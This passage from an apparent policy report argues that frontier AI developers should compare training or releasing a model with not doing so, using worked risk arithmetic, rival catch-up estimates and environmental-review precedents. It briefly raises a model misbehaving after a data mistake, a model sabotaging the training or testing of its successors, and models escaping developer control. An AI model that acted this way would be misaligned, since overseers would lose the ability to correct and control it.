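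Only one of these decisions concerned training. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a training delay in an essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as the sequel to one from September in which Amodei called for slower development. The company moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

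News reports differed on what Anthropic had stopped. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describes a delay in training, as does Slashdot. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to release. The difference matters because delaying training also delays release, while a company that pauses only release can keep training models and using them itself.

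A delay like this corresponds to the postponement that the Council on Environmental Quality, in its 1973 guidelines, told agencies not to overlook. It costs much less than cancelling a model, and the company can use the time to fix a known problem. However, six weeks is too short to pass most new laws or do much independent research.

Companies can also return to an earlier point in training. While Anthropic was training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found that a mistake in the data was teaching the model to misbehave as well as to report its misbehaviour. Correcting the data largely fixed the problem, according to Mowshowitz, but Anthropic still restarted from a point before the mistake. He thought this should have been an obvious step, not unusual caution. He adds that OpenAI paused its training runs for two weeks after serious failures of its own.

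### Bills before Congress

In early December 2026, members of the US Congress had three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes all three as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

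These would be powers to refuse, which NEPA does not provide. But Transformer describes a test of whether a model is dangerous, and mentions no duty to compare the outcome with the model to the outcome without it. A regulator could approve a model that was safe enough but nearly useless, without anyone having to consider whether a restricted version would be better.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, might indirectly encourage such a comparison. It would make developers liable for some of the unintended harm their models cause to others. A developer that expected to pay for the damage would have a financial reason to consider not releasing a risky model. This incentive would be weakest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, which could force developers to postpone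 a model.

If Congress required federal approval to release a model, NEPA might apply to AI more directly, since a private project that needs a federal permit can count as a federal action. But the Act covers effects on the physical environment. In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that regulators did not have to study the anxiety that restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island might cause, because the anxiety was too remotely connected to any physical change. A regulator would probably not have to study fraud or lost jobs under NEPA either. An engineered pandemic would do physical harm, but somebody would first have to misuse the model, and after *Seven County* an agency could argue that it does not have to consider what that person might do.

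## What would a no-action analysis of a frontier model contain?

A no-action analysis would compare the expected future with a model to the expected future without it. It would make the same comparison for safer versions of the plan. No frontier developer appears to have published a complete analysis of this kind, but environmental impact assessment supplies the structure, and AI companies' documents contain some of the material needed.

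### The decision and the options

In the analysis, a company would first state the decision it faces, such as whether to train a model that would be better than its current one at programming and biology. It would then state the model's purpose. As with a road or a reservoir, this should be a public need, such as faster medical research, and not simply the release of the company's next model.

At least three options belong in the comparison.

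| Option | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Full release | Trains the model and offers it to everybody, without special protection against dangerous uses |
| Release with safeguards | Trains the model, but blocks dangerous requests, checks who gets wider access and watches for misuse |
| No training | Keeps its current model in service and trains no successor during the period |

Anthropic's protections against biological weapons give an idea of the middle option. They include separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters.

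A company might also postpone training or use the model only internally. Internal use needs separate analysis because it prevents misuse by customers but not sabotage by the model itself. Anthropic thinks such sabotage is, for now, mainly a concern inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training or testing of its successors.

### The period and the future without the model

The analysis must cover the same period for every option. Two years is reasonable for a frontier model, because that is long enough for rivals to catch up and a longer forecast would be mostly guesswork. Ideally the period starts when training starts, since theft and sabotage can happen before release.

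The future without the new model will differ from the present. The company's current model stays in service, and customers and criminals find new uses for it. Software companies repair some of the flaws that a better model could have exploited. Other developers also release new models, which usually affects the analysis most.

### How soon would others catch up?

The best evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of ability, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was about equal to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

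The delay varies with the skill and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer delays for cybersecurity and for a test of spatial reasoning that uses photographs of IKEA furniture. *How far behind are open models* compared results from 17 tests and found a longer delay on those with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the answers may have leaked into the training data.

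| What the researchers compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Spatial reasoning, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

An assessor should use the delay for the dangerous skill, not the average delay. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

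Six months earlier, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, including its ability to exploit flaws in Firefox. The two results are not equivalent, because an attacker can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Still, they suggest one company's restraint delays some dangerous abilities by months rather than years. A closed rival model may arrive sooner than an open-weight one, since several companies are close to the frontier.

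These delays are an imperfect guide to what would happen if the leader held back. Researchers measured them while leading companies were releasing their models, which followers could study and imitate. Without the leader's model, followers might have taken longer. The figures also measure only ability, and a model's danger depends on its safeguards too. A closed rival may have better safeguards than the company's own model, while users can often remove the safeguards from an open-weight one.

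The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, studied open-weight models in 2024. In its *Recommendations*, the agency calls the delay between closed and open models the "policymaking runway", because a government can restrict an ability most effectively before it appears in a model that anyone can download. The delay has little value if nobody uses it, so an analysis that counts a six-month delay as a benefit should identify who would use those months to repair software, stock vaccines or pass a law.

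### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. With a full release, the company's model creates a 0.02% chance of catastrophe each month for 24 months. An equally risky rival model arrives after six months whether or not the company releases its own.

The effect of refusing depends on whether the rival's risk replaces the model's or adds to it. Suppose the danger is that a particular group will use AI to make a biological weapon, and that the group would use either model. Once one is available, the second adds no risk. The total chance over two years is 0.02% × 24 = 0.48% if the company proceeds and 0.02% × 18 = 0.36% if it doesn't, so the model adds 0.12 percentage points.

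Now suppose the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control. Each model may fail on its own, so the risks add up. The total is 0.48 + 0.36 = 0.84% with both models and 0.36% with only the rival. The company's model adds 0.48%, as if the rival did not exist. (Adding monthly chances slightly overstates the total, but for numbers this small the error is negligible. The exact figure for 24 months is 0.479%.)

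Safeguards that cut the model's risk to a quarter reduce these additions to 0.03% and 0.12%. The next table varies the rival's arrival.

| Rival arrives | Full release, risk replaced | Full release, risks add up | Safeguards, risk replaced | Safeguards, risks add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 0% | 0.48% | 0% | 0.12% |
| After 3 months | 0.06% | 0.48% | 0.015% | 0.12% |
| After 6 months | 0.12% | 0.48% | 0.03% | 0.12% |
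| After 12 months | 0.24% | 0.48% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Not within 24 months | 0.48% | 0.48% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

"Someone else will build it" is therefore a weaker argument than it seems. If a rival is six months behind, the argument justifies discounting three-quarters of the risk of misuse but none of the risk of losing control. It also doesn't make safeguards pointless unless an equally risky rival is already available and could cause all of the same harm.

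For a company, forecasting when the rival will arrive may also be less important than deciding whether the risks add up or one replaces the other. If the rival takes between three and ten months, roughly the range of the published estimates, a full release adds between 0.06% and 0.20% when the risk is replaced. If the risks add up instead, the figure rises to 0.48%.

A short period can hide that question. If the company looked only six months ahead, a full release would add 0.12% in both cases, because the rival would not yet have arrived.

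### Which risks does a rival replace?

In practice, replacement is often partial, as it was for coal. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI considered when a competitor's dangerous model would make a company's own model irrelevant to misuse. Criminals would have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because a criminal might use one model for the steps that the other does badly.

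The calculation can allow for this:

added risk = monthly risk × (months before the rival + share not replaced × months after it)

If the rival replaces half the risk, the model adds 0.02 × (6 + 0.5 × 18) = 0.30%.

Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, depend mainly on how many people use risky models. Their number stays about the same if the company's model only takes customers from an equally risky rival, but rises if the model brings in new users. The risk of losing control is the least replaceable, because each model can add to it. Williams and colleagues point out that two models, each with a 1% chance of loss of control, could double the probability compared with one, and that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous. A careful analysis would estimate these dangers separately and add the results.

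The analysis would also need a column showing what would happen if every comparable developer held back. In the earlier case where the risk is replaced, the company can truthfully say that refusing avoids only 0.12%. If the company goes ahead, the rival can truthfully say that refusing would avoid nothing. Yet if both refused, they would avoid the whole 0.48%, most of which appears in neither company's analysis.

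Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops a fatal disease after exposure to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each owner can argue that precautions at one mine would have changed nothing. Some courts would still hold all of them liable. No single AI company can choose the option in which everybody refrains, but a government might be able to. The Council on Environmental Quality wanted agencies to study no action partly for readers who had powers the agencies lacked.

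### Could a lone pause make the world less safe?

The example assumes that the rival behaves the same way whatever the company does. Anthropic rejected that assumption when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said responsible companies would also be unable to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

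In its announcement of the change, Anthropic gave several reasons why a pause might not persuade others to stop. Its tests often left a "zone of ambiguity", in which it could not show whether a risk was low or high. Governments had acted slowly and were more interested in competitiveness. One company might also be unable to put some of the strictest protections in place, since the research organisation RAND had concluded that nobody could yet build security strong enough to stop the most capable government hackers.

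Anthropic's argument goes further than "someone else will build it". If others build the same thing, refusing to build it reduces risk by less than it appears to. Refusing would increase risk only if the remaining developers became more dangerous, or reached dangerous abilities sooner, because Anthropic had stopped.

Without the company's safety research and the example it sets, the rival might take less care. For the worked example, the table shows how much the rival's monthly risk would have to rise before refusing no longer reduced the total risk.

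| The company's model | Risk replaced | Risks add up |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 33% | 133% |
| Release with safeguards | 8% | 33% |

If the company planned to release a model with good safeguards, a modest drop in care elsewhere could cancel the benefit of refusing to release it. If it planned a full release and the risks are additive, the rival would have to become more than twice as dangerous to cancel that benefit. Anthropic's argument therefore supports safeguarded releases much more strongly than releases in general.

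There is little evidence on whether one developer's restraint slows or speeds up the others. Anthropic lists four ways it may speed up rivals. They can copy its methods and train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Its success also attracts investment, and its chip orders encourage manufacturers to make more chips. Mowshowitz adds that companies push harder when they are behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

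This suggests that holding back would slow other developers. If it delayed the rival from the sixth month to the ninth, it would avoid another 0.06% of risk in the example, whether the rival's risk replaces the developer's or adds to it.

The pause could also speed the rival up. Customers, investors and researchers might move to it, and a company a few months behind might see a chance to take the lead. If the rival then arrived in the fourth month instead of the sixth, refusing would save 0.04% less.

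No leading developer has stopped for long enough to show which effect is larger. Mowshowitz notes that America did not lose to China during OpenAI's two-week pause in training, but such a short pause is weak evidence. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is too recent to judge.

Critics of Anthropic's change mostly accept that other companies would continue if Anthropic stopped. They object that Anthropic treats the political climate as fixed, when a leading developer could help change it by stopping and explaining why, or by campaigning more loudly for everyone to stop. Defenders answer that a company acting on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist, and that governments listen more to a company at the frontier. Both claims are plausible, but in different circumstances. A pause after a frightening and well-documented incident would be much more persuasive than one based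 on a disputed test.

Another complaint is that Anthropic had encouraged people to see its earlier promise as binding. If a company drops such a promise when rivals fail to match it, the rivals have little reason to believe its next one. Defenders reply that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed for changes, and that a rigid promise can force a company into a costly pause that does little for safety. Critics also point to the money that Anthropic's leaders stand to make from continuing. This is a good reason for somebody else to check the argument for continuing, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

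Williams and colleagues warned in October 2025, before the change, that if companies set their safeguards by comparison with their competitors, the least responsible company effectively sets the standard for the industry. Anthropic fears that careless developers will set the pace if careful ones pause, but the same can happen if careful ones weaken their safeguards to keep up.

Anthropic has promised to delay if it is clearly ahead with a model that could automate AI research. This fits the worked example well, because the bottom row of the table of arrival dates shows that a company achieves most by waiting when it has a long lead. But the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, and Anthropic can't easily know what rivals have built but not released.

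### Counting benefits by the same rule

If a rival would cause some of the harm anyway, it would also provide some of the benefit. Suppose a full release brings the public $1 billion in benefits a month, and a rival's model would bring the same amount each month, starting six months later. If customers could use either model, the company's model adds $6 billion over two years. It adds $24 billion only if the rival's model would provide separate benefits, for instance because the two models are good at different kinds of research.

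Dividing the added benefits of a full release by the added chance of catastrophe shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for the release to do more harm than good.

| | Risk replaced (0.12%) | Risks add up (0.48%) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits replaced ($6 billion) | $5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Benefits add up ($24 billion) | $20 trillion | $5 trillion |

If the company treats harms and benefits alike, the limit is $5 trillion, whether or not it subtracts what a rival would cause anyway. If it subtracts the rival's share from the harms but not from the benefits, the limit rises to $20 trillion, and the release looks four times as attractive. An opponent could make the opposite mistake, subtracting the rival's share only from the benefits, and get $1.25 trillion.

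Making different assumptions about benefits and risks is sometimes correct, though. Customers might switch easily between two programming assistants while each model could separately escape control. The benefits would then be replaced and the risks would add up, so $1.25 trillion would be the right figure. The company has to ask the same question about every harm and benefit, but the evidence may support different answers.

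Anthropic accepted part of this rule in its February report, where it tried to count only the benefits it provides beyond those of the industry as a whole. It did not estimate how much of those benefits other companies would provide if Anthropic stopped.

Safeguards complicate the comparison because filters sometimes block useful work. Suppose the filters reduce the benefits by a tenth, to $0.9 billion a month. If we leave out the cost of training, the best option depends on the cost of the catastrophe.

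| Cost of the catastrophe | Best option |
|---|---|
| Less than about $670 billion | Full release |
| $670 billion to $18 trillion | Release with safeguards |
| More than $18 trillion | No training |

These limits are the same whether the benefits and risks are both replaced or both add up. American regulators typically value a life at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million per life, a catastrophe that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, so the company should release the model with safeguards. If the catastrophe killed two million, the company should not train the model.

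If the company had left out the middle option and compared only a full release against not training the model, it would have rejected the model if a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, even though the safeguarded version is better than either.

Nobody can measure a monthly risk of 0.02%, and a real estimate might be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true risk were ten times higher, the limit for not training would fall from $18 trillion to $1.8 trillion, equivalent to about 180,000 deaths. A company would therefore have to publish a range for each number and show whether its choice would change at the pessimistic end.

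### How this differs from marginal risk

AI companies often discuss marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and the risk under some baseline. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use, including a person working without AI, models from an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. They found that at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks published by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

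A no-action analysis also measures a difference, but its baseline is the expected future without the model, including rivals that have not been released yet. A comparison with models already on the market covers only the present. In the worked example, no comparable model exists when the company releases its own, so that comparison would show an added risk of 0.02% a month. An assessor who extended that figure over two years would get 0.48%, which includes misuse that the rival would have made possible anyway after six months.

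If the company released the model the day after the rival, a snapshot might err in the opposite direction and show no added risk, even though the model would still add 0.48% if the danger was loss of control. Relying on a snapshot would also give the company a reason to let another company release first.

A no-action analysis would compare a new model with what the same people could use if it were not released. Comparing only the abilities of models can miss differences in who has access to them. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not go beyond its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk remained low with safeguards in place. But only selected partners could use Mythos Preview, and a less capable model can still give the public abilities it did not have before.

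Some companies use marginal risk to decide how strict their safeguards should be. As Williams and colleagues describe it, OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

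These are sensible conditions, but the first is hard to meet. Companies struggle to measure their own models' dangerous abilities, and a competitor may keep its safeguards secret. Even accurate judgements can cause problems, because many small relaxations of safeguards add up across the industry. The researchers find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more people.

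A no-action analysis would also need to measure marginal benefit, because marginal risk is only half of the comparison. NTIA included both when it considered restrictions on open-weight models. It recommended that the government consider intervening when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, and found too little evidence in 2024 to justify restrictions.

The analysis should report the total risk under each alternative as well as the difference between them. In the example where risks add up, it should give 0.84% and 0.36% as well as the 0.48% difference, because even the lower total might be more than the public would accept. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes this candour as a key aim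 of the company's Risk Reports.

### The published reason

The analysis ends with something like a record of decision. The company names the option it has chosen and the option with the lowest expected harm. If the two differ, it explains what benefit justifies the extra harm. It also states when it expects a rival model to appear, which risks and benefits that model would replace, and what evidence would change its mind.

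In the worked example, the company might write that it chose a release with safeguards because it expected an equally capable rival within six months, and that it would reconsider if none had appeared after nine months. Readers could soon check that forecast, but they would have to wait much longer to learn whether 0.02% was a good estimate, and they might never find out.

Someone outside the company would have to examine the reasoning, because a confident conclusion can rest on little evidence. For example, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

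Anthropic's policy already describes how such a review could work. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they see the report with very few redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. Anthropic requires a full review only when a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at other times.

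Reviewers of a no-action analysis would also need the company's training plans and its evidence about rivals. The company has good reasons to keep both secret, since competitors could learn from a published forecast how much it knows about them. It could publish a range of arrival dates for rivals' models and show the reviewers the evidence behind it. The review would have to finish before training began.

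## Should frontier AI assessments have to weigh not training or not releasing?

Many people have proposed impact assessments for AI, and some want developers to show that a system does more good than harm. It is hard to find proposals that would require the developer of a frontier model to describe the future without that model, so the arguments for and against such a duty come mostly from related debates about environmental risk, AI for particular tasks, and how strictly governments should regulate AI.

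### Who has proposed impact assessments for AI?

*FactSheets* (2018), a proposal for suppliers of AI services to publish standard information about them, described the environmental impact statement as one of several models from other fields. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first published in 2019, extended the idea to private organisations. It also drew on the racial impact statements that some American states write for proposed criminal laws. Arkansas, Wisconsin and Kentucky have considered making lawmakers explain their course of action when a statement finds a racial disparity, though lawmakers could still pass the law.

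Proposals about AI for a particular task come closest to requiring a no-action alternative. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) offers a template for the assessments that EU law requires of some users of AI. Assessors must say why they favour AI over other solutions. At the end, when they know more about the likely harm, they answer again and consider whether a solution without AI could achieve the same results at lower risk. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) has outside assessors look for evidence that a system outperforms the status quo and other alternatives, and grade whether its benefits outweigh its harms. One possible grade is for projects that went ahead despite strong evidence that the benefits did not outweigh the harms.

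Proposals for general-purpose models are less specific about the alternatives. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report for the German Informatics Society, recommends a test that weighs social benefits against environmental and justice costs. A developer would have to complete it before releasing a model, deploying it on a large scale or building major infrastructure. Some models would presumably fail and stay unreleased. But the recommendations do not name a no-action alternative or require a separate test before a training run.

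*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls for environmental rules that require impact and cost assessments for large AI deployments. It also calls for funding for open, efficient models that communities can build on, so the alternative it proposes is a different kind of AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, advise the state to balance AI's benefits against its material risks. They warn that early choices can commit society to one path for a long time, which is a good reason to study the option of not proceeding. However, they ask policymakers to do the balancing and mainly want information from companies.

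In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to US Senate leaders. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, even internally. Their letter is about whether models are safe enough, and they did not ask anyone to weigh a model's benefits or consider doing without it.

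### What would the duty add?

The main argument for requiring assessments to weigh not training or not releasing a model is that existing assessments take the model for granted. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) describes how American and European lawmakers have both turned to risk regulation to govern AI. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, she points out that this is a normative choice, because regulating a technology's risks assumes that people will develop it.

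*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an invented company, RobotCorp, that wants its programmers to produce more software. It could train them better, hire programmers in a cheaper country, buy conventional tools or use AI coding agents. But RobotCorp frames its decision as whether AI coding agents can be safely deployed, which excludes the other three options before anyone has compared them.

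Frontier developers also tend to start from this narrower question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual sequence in risk management, in which a company can release a product once the risk is acceptable. The company doesn't have to say at any stage what anyone would lose if it didn't release the product.

The duty would also change the baseline for judging safeguards. In the previous section's example, where the risks of two companies' models add up, one company's model adds 0.48 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe without safeguards and 0.12 points with them. If the company compares the model with safeguards only to the same model without them, it can report that it has reduced the risk by 0.36 points. Compared with not training the model, releasing it with safeguards increases the risk by 0.12 points. Both statements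 are true, but a reader who sees only the reduction may think the release makes the world safer.

Ziosi and colleagues note that companies in safety-critical industries often have to show that they cannot reasonably reduce a risk further. This requirement is stricter than a simple threshold because a company must keep adding safeguards as long as they are worth their cost, but it compares the product only with safer versions of itself.

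Finally, the duty would put the developer's reasons on record. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that customers need such a record as much as the public does. A hospital has to answer to its patients and a bank to its regulator, so both need to know who checked an AI system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome. A comparison of alternatives would add the developer's reasons for going ahead.

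Governments could read several of these records together to see whether developers would be willing to wait if others did too. Suppose four developers each write that they would prefer to wait but expect the other three to continue. Each has a reasonable excuse for continuing, but together the four statements suggest that an agreement to wait might succeed.

### O'Brien's case for comparing alternatives

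The botanist and campaigner Mary O'Brien made the best-known argument for comparing alternatives in *Making Better Environmental Decisions* (2000). Her premise was that damage to health or the environment is unacceptable when reasonable alternatives exist. She wanted officials to examine several options and choose the least damaging one that served the public, instead of asking whether a single option was safe enough.

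In the 1980s, O'Brien worked with a small group in Oregon that proposed other ways to replant Douglas firs on cleared federal land, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat, *With AI plan, Trump keeps chipping away at a foundational environmental law*. The Forest Service was spraying herbicides from the air to help the firs grow, and maintained that the effects on people and red alder trees were not a problem. O'Brien says the spray was killing alders that helped the young firs. A court, applying NEPA, made the Service redo its analysis. An official who asked only whether the spray was safe enough could have overlooked whether the firs needed it.

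In an essay for the magazine *Wild Earth* in the winter of 1992–93, O'Brien wrote that risk assessors work out how much damage to allow, when they should find out how little damage people could do. She described the Limits of Acceptable Change Committee, a citizens' group that advised on managing the Snake River on the border of Oregon and Idaho. The questions it raised included how many more jet boats the river could stand, whereas a committee with a different task might have asked what the river needed.

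She had two other complaints that apply well to frontier AI. The first was that assessors study one chemical at a time, although people are exposed to mixtures. AI companies also mostly judge each danger separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks often don't explain how to combine the dangers into an overall judgement. Her second complaint was that assessors decide what risk is acceptable for other people, as AI companies do when they set limits on risks that the public bears.

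Some environmentalists wanted to replace risk assessment with an approach modeled on NEPA. RACHEL's *Making Good Decisions*, an environmental newsletter article, recommends the Act's requirement to examine all reasonable alternatives, partly because most people cannot follow the mathematics of a risk assessment and so have no say in the result.

### The reply from risk analysts

Branden Johnson, a research scientist at New Jersey's environmental department who had worked with risk assessors for several years, reviewed O'Brien's book in 2001. He agreed that officials too often ask how much harm people can endure, even when the harm is avoidable. He expected that looking at more than one option would improve decisions on balance, but by less than she hoped.

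Johnson's main objection was that most of the faults O'Brien found in risk assessment affect any attempt to predict the future. Comparing four options requires estimating the harm from each, so a comparison contains several risk assessments. O'Brien acknowledged this in several places. Johnson also thought that a comparison would be easier to manipulate, because it has more figures to adjust and more parties with an interest in adjusting them. And just as businesses use arguments about risk to postpone regulation, they could delay a protective measure until somebody had compared it with the alternatives.

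He also thought O'Brien was too confident that the better option would be obvious. Disinfecting drinking water creates harmful by-products, but using less disinfectant can let microbes spread. Removing asbestos has sometimes done more harm than leaving it in place, as has steam-cleaning beaches after oil spills. O'Brien had discussed the danger of options whose harm is uncertain, but not the possibility that assessors had overestimated the harm or that the alternative would be worse.

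He added that good risk assessors prefer to estimate which of several risks is largest and avoid declaring anything safe. Some risk specialists have since proposed starting with the possible solutions and studying the risks only as much as needed to choose between them. This would keep most of O'Brien's method without rejecting risk assessment.

Johnson's reply is a convincing argument against replacing risk assessment with a comparison of options, but a much weaker one against adding a comparison to it. The worked example in the previous section needed an estimate of the monthly risk to compare the options. A threshold also helps when even the least harmful option is too dangerous. If one option has a 2% chance of catastrophe and the others have 3%, the public might reasonably reject all of them. A frontier developer would therefore need both risk assessment and a comparison of options.

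O'Brien also argued that people can reverse a decision to protect nature but often cannot reverse damage to it. This is partly true of AI. A company that decides not to train a model this year can train it next year, while nobody can recall published weights. But if the model would have helped to develop a medicine, training it a year later will not help patients who died in the meantime.

### Can anyone make the comparison?

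Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, which is also when they are hardest to detect. The amount of computing used in training can be a poor predictor of a model's abilities. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, to regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Within weeks of the vote, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that would almost certainly have been exempt, even though it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming.

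A company can reduce this problem by revising the analysis as it learns more, as the courts expected of the breeder reactor programme. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) reviews the history of environmental impact statements and argues that a document written once is inadequate for AI systems because they change.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as a whole, identified for instance by their annual research spending, instead of regulating particular models. A company could then study the option of training nothing more capable than its current models for the coming year, which would require fewer predictions about any one model. But the study must not turn into one of whether the company should exist, because that would hide a bad model among good ones, as Anthropic's comparison of February 2026 could have done. The company would also need to add a short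 update for each major model.

The benefits of a general-purpose model are also very hard to add up, because people use it for everything from homework to drug design. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) argue that nobody can yet determine with scientific certainty whether the benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks. They define transformative AI as AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They rely instead on the rough rule that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run.

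That rule may be reasonable for a whole technology, but it is little help in deciding on one model. A company deciding on its next model needs to know what it would add to the models people already have, not the value of AI or even the model's total benefits. It can work backwards from the risk. Suppose a model adds a 0.12% chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $12 billion. The company then has to judge whether the model would bring at least $12 billion in extra benefits, which is easier than estimating the benefits exactly. If the risk could be ten times higher or lower, the expected harm ranges from $1.2 billion to $120 billion. A company that expects $200 billion in extra benefits could proceed with some confidence, but one that expects $10 billion could not tell whether the benefits would exceed the expected harm.

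Companies that say their models do more good than harm have already made a judgement about benefits and harms. If nobody can weigh the benefits well enough to compare going ahead with not training or not releasing a model, these companies can't support their claim either.

### Would companies do it honestly?

A company could define its purpose so that doing nothing can never meet it. If the purpose is to release the most capable model on the market, keeping the current model cannot achieve it. American agencies and applicants have defined the purposes of road and airport projects this way.

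The rules could prevent the crudest versions by requiring a purpose that names a public need, and by saying that no action belongs in the comparison whether or not it meets that purpose. They could also copy the European template and make the company reconsider the alternatives after it has studied the harm. A company could still exaggerate the need. RobotCorp could say that it wants programmers who work ten times faster, which training them better would never achieve. An outside reviewer would have to ask why they need to be ten times faster.

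Even an accurate analysis can become a formality, as Selbst expected of algorithmic impact assessments. A frontier developer could include a no-training option in every report, reject it with the same two paragraphs each time, and still comply with the law.

Reviewers can make it harder for a company to reuse its last report by checking for answers specific to the new model. A company might have to name the three most valuable things people could do with the new model but not the current one, and give evidence for each. A year later, reviewers could check whether anyone had done them. A company that had been wrong four times in a row would find it harder to use the same argument again. This check works better for predicted benefits than for catastrophes, because a year without a catastrophe proves little about a small risk.

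A badly designed duty to weigh not training or not releasing a model could become an empty routine. This is a serious objection, but it also applies to safety tests. Companies can repeat the same tests and declare the same low risk, yet few people conclude that they should stop testing.

### What would delay cost?

Winter and Bullock argue that strict precaution ignores the harm that regulation itself can do. Their main example is nuclear power. They think excessive regulation made it too expensive, so countries burned more fossil fuel, and hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from the polluted air.

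This is a good argument against judging a technology only by its own risks, but it supports a no-action analysis. If regulators had compared each nuclear power station with the coal plant that would otherwise supply the electricity, they would have counted deaths from coal pollution under "no action". A radiation threshold would not have revealed those deaths. The same applies to Winter and Bullock's point that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. A developer with evidence for this could list the lost chance of prevention among the harms of not training its model, provided it applied the same standard of evidence to the catastrophes the model might cause.

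The comparison can also show that waiting is worse than releasing now. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a month. With two months' delay, the company could add safeguards that reduce the chance of catastrophe from 0.12% to 0.03%, but 2,000 more people would die in the meantime. If the catastrophe would kill two million people, the safeguards would save 1,800 lives on average, so the company should release the model now and add the safeguards as soon as it can. If the catastrophe would kill four million, the safeguards would save 3,600 lives on average, and the company should wait.

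The analysis also takes time. A typical American impact statement takes more than two years, longer than a frontier model usually stays at the frontier. But a company could do most of the work during the months it spends preparing a training run, so the delay might be only a few weeks. The delay would be longer if opponents could challenge each analysis in court and halt training until a judge ruled.

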